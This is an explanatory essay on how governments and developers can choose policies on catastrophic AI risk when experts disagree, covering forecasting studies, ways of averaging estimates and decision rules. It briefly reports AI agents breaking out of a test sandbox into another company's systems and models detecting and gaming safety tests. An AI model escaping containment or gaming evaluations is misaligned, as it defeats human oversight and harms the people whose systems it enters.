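# Choosing policy on catastrophic AI risk when experts disagree

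## What the experts disagree about and what must be decided

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm too great for a society to absorb readily, such as mass deaths, the failure of power, water or banking across a whole country, or, at the extreme, human extinction. People could cause such harm by using AI to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure. It could also come from loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The report synthesises the science and is the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel drawn from over 30 countries and international organisations.

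Informed people disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Governments and AI developers have to decide what to do before these groups agree, and even a decision to do nothing relies on a guess about which experts are right. A ministry has to decide whether a company may release a model without outside tests, and the company has to decide how much time and money to spend on guarding it.

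### The split in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, told the same newspaper that AI development should stop now. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Stuart Russell, a computer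 scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP, in a report that ran in Gulf News, that his fears of extinction do not concern current systems and that human misuse is the higher risk for the next year or two.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they all rest on critical assumptions that nobody can test. In 2025, he and his colleagues examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they could not rule out extinction, but each route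 required human action, and whoever attempted it would have to overcome significant constraints. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that people can still control and manage the situation.

The two camps interpret even the same event differently. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* presents the break-in as a glimpse of what worries the builders of these systems. LeCun blames the sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents, which he calls "leaky and horribly designed". These views can both be right, because a bad sandbox left a gap and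 the agents were able to use it. It is unclear whether better sandboxes will hold more capable agents.

Each side also doubts the other's motives, though those motives are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to a September 2026 commentary from GZERO Media, talk of all-powerful models helps them do that. Big Technology's writer replies that the warnings invite pauses and hearings, which hurt a company that must grow to justify its valuation. LeCun has a new AI company of his own.

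### Four disputes inside one

The debate mixes four separate questions. Probability is how likely a catastrophe is, and severity is how bad it would be. Time sensitivity is how much less a safeguard achieves if a government or company adopts it later. Recoverability is whether society could return to a good path after a harm or a policy mistake, and what that would take.

An invented case shows why it helps to separate what the experts disagree about from what must be decided. A government can adopt a testing rule for the most powerful models. The rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. Officials compare the $10 billion with the fall in expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability.

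The rule is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is above 1%. An official who puts the chance at 10% expects the rule to avert $100 billion of loss and should adopt it, while a colleague who puts it at 0.1% expects the rule to avert $1 billion and should refuse, even if they agree on everything else. Estimates can easily differ this much. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have the capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, arrives at 12.5%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance arrives at 0.1%.

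People who agree on the odds of a disaster can still reach opposite conclusions about a rule if they disagree about how severe the disaster would be. If both officials put the odds at 0.5%, the rule averts $5 billion in expected losses from a $2 trillion disaster, which is less than the rule costs, but $50 billion from a $20 trillion disaster, which is more. The GZERO commentary differs from the doomsayers mainly on severity. Its author expects "crisis risks", events that could cause panic and loss of life without ending civilisation, and wants regulation because of them.

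Whether to act now or wait depends partly on whether the rule would work as well later. Suppose the officials agree on 10% and $2 trillion, the danger is more than a year away, and a year's work on test methods would cut the cost of the rule from $10 billion to $4 billion. If the rule would still halve the risk next year, waiting is slightly better, with a net gain of $96 billion against $90 billion. But dangerous models could be in wide use by then, leaving the rule able to remove only a tenth of the risk. In that case waiting would yield $16 billion, while acting now would still yield $90 billion.

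Real experts differ on this at least as sharply as on the odds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI systems reach "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that new capabilities will take decades to affect the world because there are so many bottlenecks along the way. On his view, delaying most rules by a year would do little harm.

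The choice between preventing harm and preparing to repair it depends on how much of the damage could be repaired. Suppose the officials agree on everything so far and have $10 billion to spend on either the testing rule or repair (backup power, vaccine factories and trained emergency staff). The rule averts $100 billion of expected loss. Repair is the better choice if it could make good 80% of the damage, which would avert $160 billion, but not if it could make good only 10%, which would avert $20 billion. AI optimists lean towards the 80% figure. According to the Los Angeles Times, they point out that people fixed the Y2K bug and other supposed dooms as problems emerged. That record is real, but it could not include a disaster that left nobody to fix the damage. Some steps are also irreversible for ordinary reasons. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that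 make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies.

Policy mistakes differ in the same way. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty that turns out to be useless, but a ban on training might have more lasting effects. In November 2026, after Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had called for a pause, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If Hodak is right, the surveillance used to enforce a ban could continue after the ban is no longer needed.

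### Risk, deep uncertainty and values

Motor insurers face risk in the ordinary sense because they can calculate the odds from the records of millions of past drivers. Two competent actuaries with the same records will quote nearly the same figure. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophe, and the camps agree about this more than their tone suggests. After giving his 10% figure, Hinton added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Big Technology's writer calls the risk completely unquantifiable. In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their own essays, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy.

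That objection also applies to small numbers, since a person who says "one in a million" has no more records to go on than Hubinger has. A government that removes every percentage from its papers still has to decide whether the risk is worth paying to reduce.

Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how actions lead to outcomes, or on how to value the outcomes. AI policy involves all three disagreements, and the one about the model is the easiest to overlook. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world. It rejects the picture of AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds nearly the opposite model. He told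 the public-affairs broadcaster TVW that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". If Scher is right, the time to intervene is before anyone builds such a system. Rules for hospitals, banks and power companies matter more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because much of the danger then depends on how people use AI. Averaging the two camps' probability estimates would hide this difference.

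Disagreement over values needs separate treatment, because more evidence will not end it. Suppose two officials accept the same forecast that a one-year halt to AI development would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand, but would delay medicines that would have saved a million people. With eight billion people alive, the halt would save 800,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the million lost to the delay. The first official counts only people alive today and opposes the halt. The second also counts people not yet born. Even if she includes only eight billion of them, the expected saving doubles to 1.6 million lives, so she supports the halt.

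Lost benefits raise the same difficulty, because people weigh a cure that arrives late differently from a disaster that somebody causes. Political power raises it too. LeCun told TVW that he regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, which is partly a forecast but also reflects how much he cares about who controls what people read and hear. Scher could see a safeguard that concentrates AI in a few supervised companies as a gain, while LeCun could see it as a loss, even if both expected it to work.

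### The safeguards on offer

The proposals draw on nine kinds of safeguard, listed roughly from least to most intrusive. Disclosure obliges developers to tell regulators or the public what their models can do and how they safeguard them. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Incident reporting collects accounts of failures so that others can learn from them. Security keeps agents inside their sandboxes and prevents theft of the models. Resilience prepares society for harm that the other safeguards fail to prevent, for instance by hardening power grids against cyberattack. Liability makes developers pay for the damage their models do to other people. Licensing forbids anyone to build or release certain models without permission. Russell wants it for AI and cites aviation and medicine as precedents. Pacing limits how fast developers extend or deploy AI capabilities, without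 necessarily stopping them, as when OpenAI suspended training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. Halting stops a whole class of development. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would ban work on superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

People's views on catastrophe don't reliably predict which policies on this list they will support. Bloomberg's editors, in an editorial reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, think the extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus, yet they ask Congress for mandatory disclosure, clearer liability, money for testing and stronger cyber defences. Kapoor doubts claims about superintelligence but expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over cyber defenders in the next few years, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor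 de muncă*, a Romanian summary of interviews in *WIRED*. On the worried side, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, rather than to slow AI down now, because society "may need the option to buy time".

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching useless or harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may happen first.

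An early rule on testing before release, for example, can misfire. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A law that fixed the test methods of 2024 would require companies to keep running tests that newer models can recognise. It might also lead others to believe that the problem had been dealt with.

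Russell suspects that governments may need "a massive, Chernobyl-scale disaster" before they act. Even careful evidence can become outdated before officials can use it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, from material that had appeared before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. The break-in at Hugging Face happened five months later. It fell well short of a system that nobody could bring back under control, but officials who had relied on the February description would have been preparing for much less capable agents.

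Amodei's change of mind can be used to argue both for waiting and for acting sooner. When others proposed slowing AI development in 2023, he saw little sense in it because the models of the day were too weak to act as coherent agents or to deceive people in significant ways. By September 2026 he called the situation "totally different", because current systems provide far more evidence about what they can do and how they fail. A defender of waiting can say that those three years produced the knowledge needed to write a good rule. But some of that knowledge came from attacks on real companies. Amodei also warned that, without sufficient safeguards, AI could within six to twelve months be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet, which would leave little time to use the evidence.

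## Finding out where the disagreement lies

An expert's estimate of the chance of disaster does not show which safeguards they would support, so a ministry choosing a safeguard has to ask for more than a percentage.

### How to ask

The first step is to specify the outcome and the date. An answer to "Will AI be catastrophic?" can't be checked, and two experts who answer it may have different events in mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), forecasters who doubt that AI will destroy humanity answered two more exact questions. Their median estimate was about 0.1% for AI causing extinction or a million-year collapse by 2100, and roughly ten times as high, 1%, for AI killing more than 60% of people within five years.

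The ministry should also ask each expert for a range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, LEAP, found that disagreement between the experts made up only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which a single number conceals. For example, in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century. The survey defined this as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that it would arrive in 2039 or earlier, so an official who heard only "2050" could have safeguards ready eleven years too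 late.

An expert's reasons matter because her forecast can depend on the policy being decided. If she puts the risk at 2% because she expects governments to impose strict rules in time, a government cannot use her estimate to justify having no rules.

To separate facts from values, the ministry can ask each expert how high the chance of disaster would have to be before they supported a rule. Suppose Anna puts the chance at 1% and would support licensing at anything above 0.5%. Ben puts it at 5% but would tolerate 10% for the sake of faster medical research. Ben's estimate is five times Anna's, yet he opposes licensing and she supports it. If new evidence brought them both to 3%, neither would change position. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, so a ministry that inferred his policy position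 from his forecast would have got it wrong.

Where the dispute is about facts, the next step is to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate. In an illustration from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be reassuring. If it is, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it isn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. (Weighted by their chances, the two must average to her original 25%, and they do, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.) The researchers ranked questions by how far the answer would move people on average, so an event that would change estimates a lot but that almost nobody expects scores low.

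Whoever briefs the minister should then keep the spread visible, giving the highest and lowest answers along with the middle one.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to establish what evidence would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one after its 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions, was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly thought through the arguments for worrying.

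Rosenberg and colleagues tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the team began its search for them with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants read background material and argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent, summarised the opponent's view and looked for cruxes. The project produced about 250 candidate cruxes.

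The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe (extinction or the million-year collapse) by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion explains little of even these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics, so the two ranges still did not overlap.

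Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for this disagreement, since members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Opponents in other fields also talk at length and still disagree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

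The two groups agreed on more than is apparent from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI (extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being) over the next thousand years. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

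These expectations rested on different views of history. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Fisher and Severini (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *Making AI Inevitable*, based on the public debate. They attribute the disagreement over whether AI will transform society more to beliefs about how technology develops over the long run than to technical facts, and conclude that computer scientists should not be the only people who count as experts on it. That is a reason for a ministry to include historians and economists on the panel as well.

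Few events before 2030 seemed likely to bring the groups together. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The best cruxes for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power. Evidence that changes minds on one side may therefore have no effect on the other.

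This was a small study whose organisers deliberately picked people who disagreed. It explains why thoughtful people can continue to disagree strongly, but it cannot show how many experts hold each view. Its forecasts date from spring 2023.

### What the experts forecast in 2026

The institute's LEAP surveys are more recent and cover a wider group. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports panellists' forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June, of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. In a slow-progress scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

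The panel's estimates of 2% and 10% apply to slow and rapid AI progress respectively, so neither is its overall estimate. An official who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would put the overall risk at about 4%. One who expects rapid progress would put it at 10%, so much of the apparent disagreement about danger may come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The forecasters agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The answer depends partly on what governments do.

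The camps agree much more closely about lesser harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts about extinction in 2022. Members of the public gave 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A minister could start reducing both risks before experts agree on the odds of extinction.

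Opinion has shifted slightly since 2025. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, panellists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The 2025 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those within their expertise. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The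 highest estimates were for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%.

Those numbers, which look far more alarming than the forecasts of extinction, cover a much wider range of outcomes. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths would be horrific but would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, and the financial threshold requires no deaths. Severe, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy could also qualify, so two experts may have given the same percentage to very different futures. Earlier tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, and forecasters put the chance of that happening by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

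| Who answered | Outcome | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues: concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or million-year collapse | 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or million-year collapse | 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
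| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues: experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Adding up the 18 risks would also be wrong. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If the same disaster counted under all 18 headings, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also caution that small changes in the severity scale could push individual risks across the 10% line. The estimate for false information is 12.8%, and its 95% confidence interval (8.9% to 18.1%) includes 10%.

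The comparison between risks is more useful than the absolute figures. When the experts imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by governments and organisations, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the figure for races between developers or states fell from 16.6% to 7%. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm also stayed above 10%. The panel evidently expected affordable measures to reduce the risks but leave much of them in place. But nobody told the experts which measures to imagine, so these drops don't estimate the effect of any actual law.

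### Why an average can decide the answer

A minister given risk estimates of 20% by one group and 0.12% by another may ask for a single number. The arithmetic mean is 10.06%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is about 1.55%. If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 5%, the minister would adopt it using the first mean and reject it using the second, and may not know that the decision depended on which mean was used.

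Someone who thinks that one of the two groups is right, and that each is equally likely to be, should use the arithmetic mean, because their overall chance of disaster is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity and people tend to be wrong by factors of ten rather than by a few percentage points.

Each mean is also sensitive to a different kind of extreme answer. Suppose the sceptics' figure were 0.0001%, the lowest anyone gave at the end of the 2023 project. The arithmetic mean would stay at almost exactly 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.045%. One very confident sceptic can therefore lower a geometric mean almost as far as they like, while the sceptics' exact figures hardly affect an arithmetic mean.

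The median of all 22 participants has the same problem. The sceptics' highest estimate was 2% and the concerned participants' lowest was 2.4%, so the median would be 2.2%, which lies between the two camps. It would also depend on the organisers' decision to recruit eleven people from each camp. With twelve sceptics and ten concerned participants, the median would have fallen to 2% or less without anyone changing their mind. An official who must have one number should see it calculated in several ways, alongside the two figures that produced it.

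### The case against using these numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), would give the minister none of these averages. AI forecasters have no equivalent of the motor insurer's records, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to use instead. We can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. For example, astronomers can calculate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact should occur from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and governance, which AI risk depends on.

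That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or lower and a quarter put it at 12% or higher.

Track records are not a reliable way to decide whom to believe either, because exaggerating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, the second forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Yet under the Brier score, a standard measure that averages squared errors, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

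They suspect that such exaggeration is common, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the field and make forecasts about it. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a ban on releasing open models would do real harm to particular companies and users on the basis of a guess. They don't object to forecasts made as an academic exercise or to help private companies.

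Ezra Karger, a co-author of the institute's studies, replied to the general worry in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely state this assumption. A survey makes such beliefs explicit, he says, even if the experts and forecasters all turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason to record their estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimates are reliable.

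The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to check its forecasters' accuracy. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. That result helps the critics more than the institute, since it gives a minister no reason to prefer either group of forecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who are good at medium-term prediction see the long-term risks differently. Even then, a minister who relied on those people would have to assume that skill at five-year questions carries over to questions about extinction.

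The charge of exaggeration is less well supported, because experts can also underestimate how fast AI improves. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. The figure on METR's chart was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. This is little direct evidence about extinction, but someone who expects rapid AI progress to come later than it does will probably underestimate the near-term danger.

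The critique is also much stronger against some forecasts than others. Insurers and power companies have long records of cyberattacks and blackouts, so a forecast about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage has some evidence behind it. A minister could reasonably use the 62% when planning the defence of the power grid, but treat the 20% and 0.12% as summaries of two world views and judge them by the reasons given for each.

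### Separating the story from the price

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the lack of past cases. They think the problem is more basic than missing probabilities, because analysts have not yet imagined many of the possible disasters. Someone who estimates risk only from past events gives everything else a probability of zero.

Carpenter and colleagues borrow their remedy from terrorism insurance. Under an American federal programme, insurers have had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday, with a given wind, although no such attack had occurred. Carpenter and colleagues would have standing teams write AI scenarios in similar detail, including the chain of causes and the points where someone could intervene. Insurance underwriters, working separately,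 would then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise to identify more and more disasters that no one had imagined before.

In its simplest form, the calculation gives the total loss up to time t as X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of events by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. If underwriters expected a certain kind of AI-assisted attack once in 50 years, at an average cost of $200 billion, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year. An official can dispute the 50 years or the $200 billion separately, which is harder to do with a single estimate of "10%".

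Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and the underwriters should stay independent. If the two groups merged, people who had spent weeks on a vivid story would be apt to find it likely, and underwriters who chose the stories might favour those they know how to price. Separation can temper alarm as well as complacency, because the person who estimates the risk of a frightening scenario did not write it.

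The insurers in the Atlanta terrorism exercise, however, only had to assume that the bomb had gone off and estimate the losses. Underwriters of AI scenarios would also have to estimate how often such events happen, with no history of claims to guide them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to that estimate as much as to any other, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. The cost estimates are more reliable. A hospital network or a grid operator can work out what a month without its computers would cost, and which backups would shorten the outage, without knowing whether the chance of such an outage is one in ten or one in a thousand.

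## Choosing a rule for the decision

A minister who has mapped the disagreement still has to choose one strategy based on several incompatible forecasts. Decision theorists have proposed various rules for doing this, and four of them matter most for AI policy. Two ministries that agree on every forecast but use different rules could choose different policies, with one halting AI development and the other licensing it.

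All four rules start from a table. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes the standard form, which has a row for each available act, a column for each way the world could turn out, and a consequence in every cell. Drawing up the table is a large part of the work, because someone has to think of the acts and divide up the possibilities before applying any rule, and an act left out of the table can't be chosen.

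### A table of losses

The table below is an invented example, with losses scored from 0 (no loss) to 100 (the worst). In the mild future, existing institutions can absorb any harm from AI. In the correctable future the harm is serious but society recovers, and in the irreversible future it doesn't. The Wait policy adds no safeguards. Prepare requires disclosure and evaluations and gives a regulator stronger powers to use if needed. License requires a permit to build the most capable models, and Halt stops work on them. Halt's loss of 35 represents the medicines and other benefits that people would go without. It is the same in every future, on the assumption that the halt works.

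| Strategy | Mild | Correctable | Irreversible | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Prepare | 2 | 15 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| License | 12 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 12 |
| Halt | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Before applying any rule, an official should remove dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree on this step, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), and the hard part is choosing among the strategies that remain. Here all four remain. Wait is best in the mild future, License in the correctable one and Halt in the irreversible one. Prepare is never the best, so no camp would choose it if certain of its own forecast, but no single rival dominates it.

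### Expected loss

An official who is willing to put a probability on each future can multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results:

E(a) = p₁L(a,1) + p₂L(a,2) + p₃L(a,3)

The rule is to choose the strategy with the smallest expected loss, p₁L(a,1) + p₂L(a,2) + p₃L(a,3), where L(a,1) is the loss from strategy a in the first future, p₁ is the probability of that future, and the other terms are defined in the same way. For an official who gives the three futures probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, Prepare has an expected loss of 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 15 + 0.01 × 70 = 3.85. The next table shows the same calculation for four officials.

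| Mild / correctable / irreversible | Wait | Prepare | License | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 / 0 | 0.40 | 2.13 | 11.98 | 35 | Wait |
| 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 | 4.60 | 3.85 | 12.15 | 35 | Prepare |
| 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 36.00 | 20.80 | 17.80 | 35 | License |
| 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.85 | 89.00 | 61.10 | 39.85 | 35 | Halt |

Prepare is the best choice for the second official because it adds little loss if AI turns out to be harmless and prevents much of the loss if it doesn't. This holds even though Prepare isn't the best option in any single future.

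The main objection is that the answer depends on probabilities that nobody can defend. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that a policy that looks best on someone's best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, on others that the evidence does not rule out. The philosopher John Broome, whom they quote on climate policy, would keep the rule anyway, and his advice to officials is to "do your best with probabilities and values".

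An official rarely needs an exact probability. In this table, Halt beats License only if the chance of the irreversible future is about 70% or more, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. Prepare beats Wait if the combined chance of the two worse futures is more than about 7%. Two officials who put the chance of irreversible harm at 5% and 50% should therefore both reject Halt. An official can calculate these break-even points first and then ask the experts only whether their estimates fall above or below each one.

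### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule, or maximin, needs no probabilities. The official finds the largest loss in each row and chooses the strategy for which it is smallest:

choose a to minimise max L(a,i) over all futures i

The rule selects Halt because Halt's worst loss (35) is lower than License's (45). According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Wald studied the rule in 1950.

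A well-known experiment shows why people might want a rule without probabilities. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, while another holds red and blue in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whether they have to bet on red or on blue, although no single estimate of the second urn's contents could justify both preferences. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, accepts that avoiding the unknown odds may be irrational in a laboratory but thinks it is often sensible elsewhere. If two models of a situation have completely different implications, the people using them probably don't understand the situation, and the truth could differ from both models.

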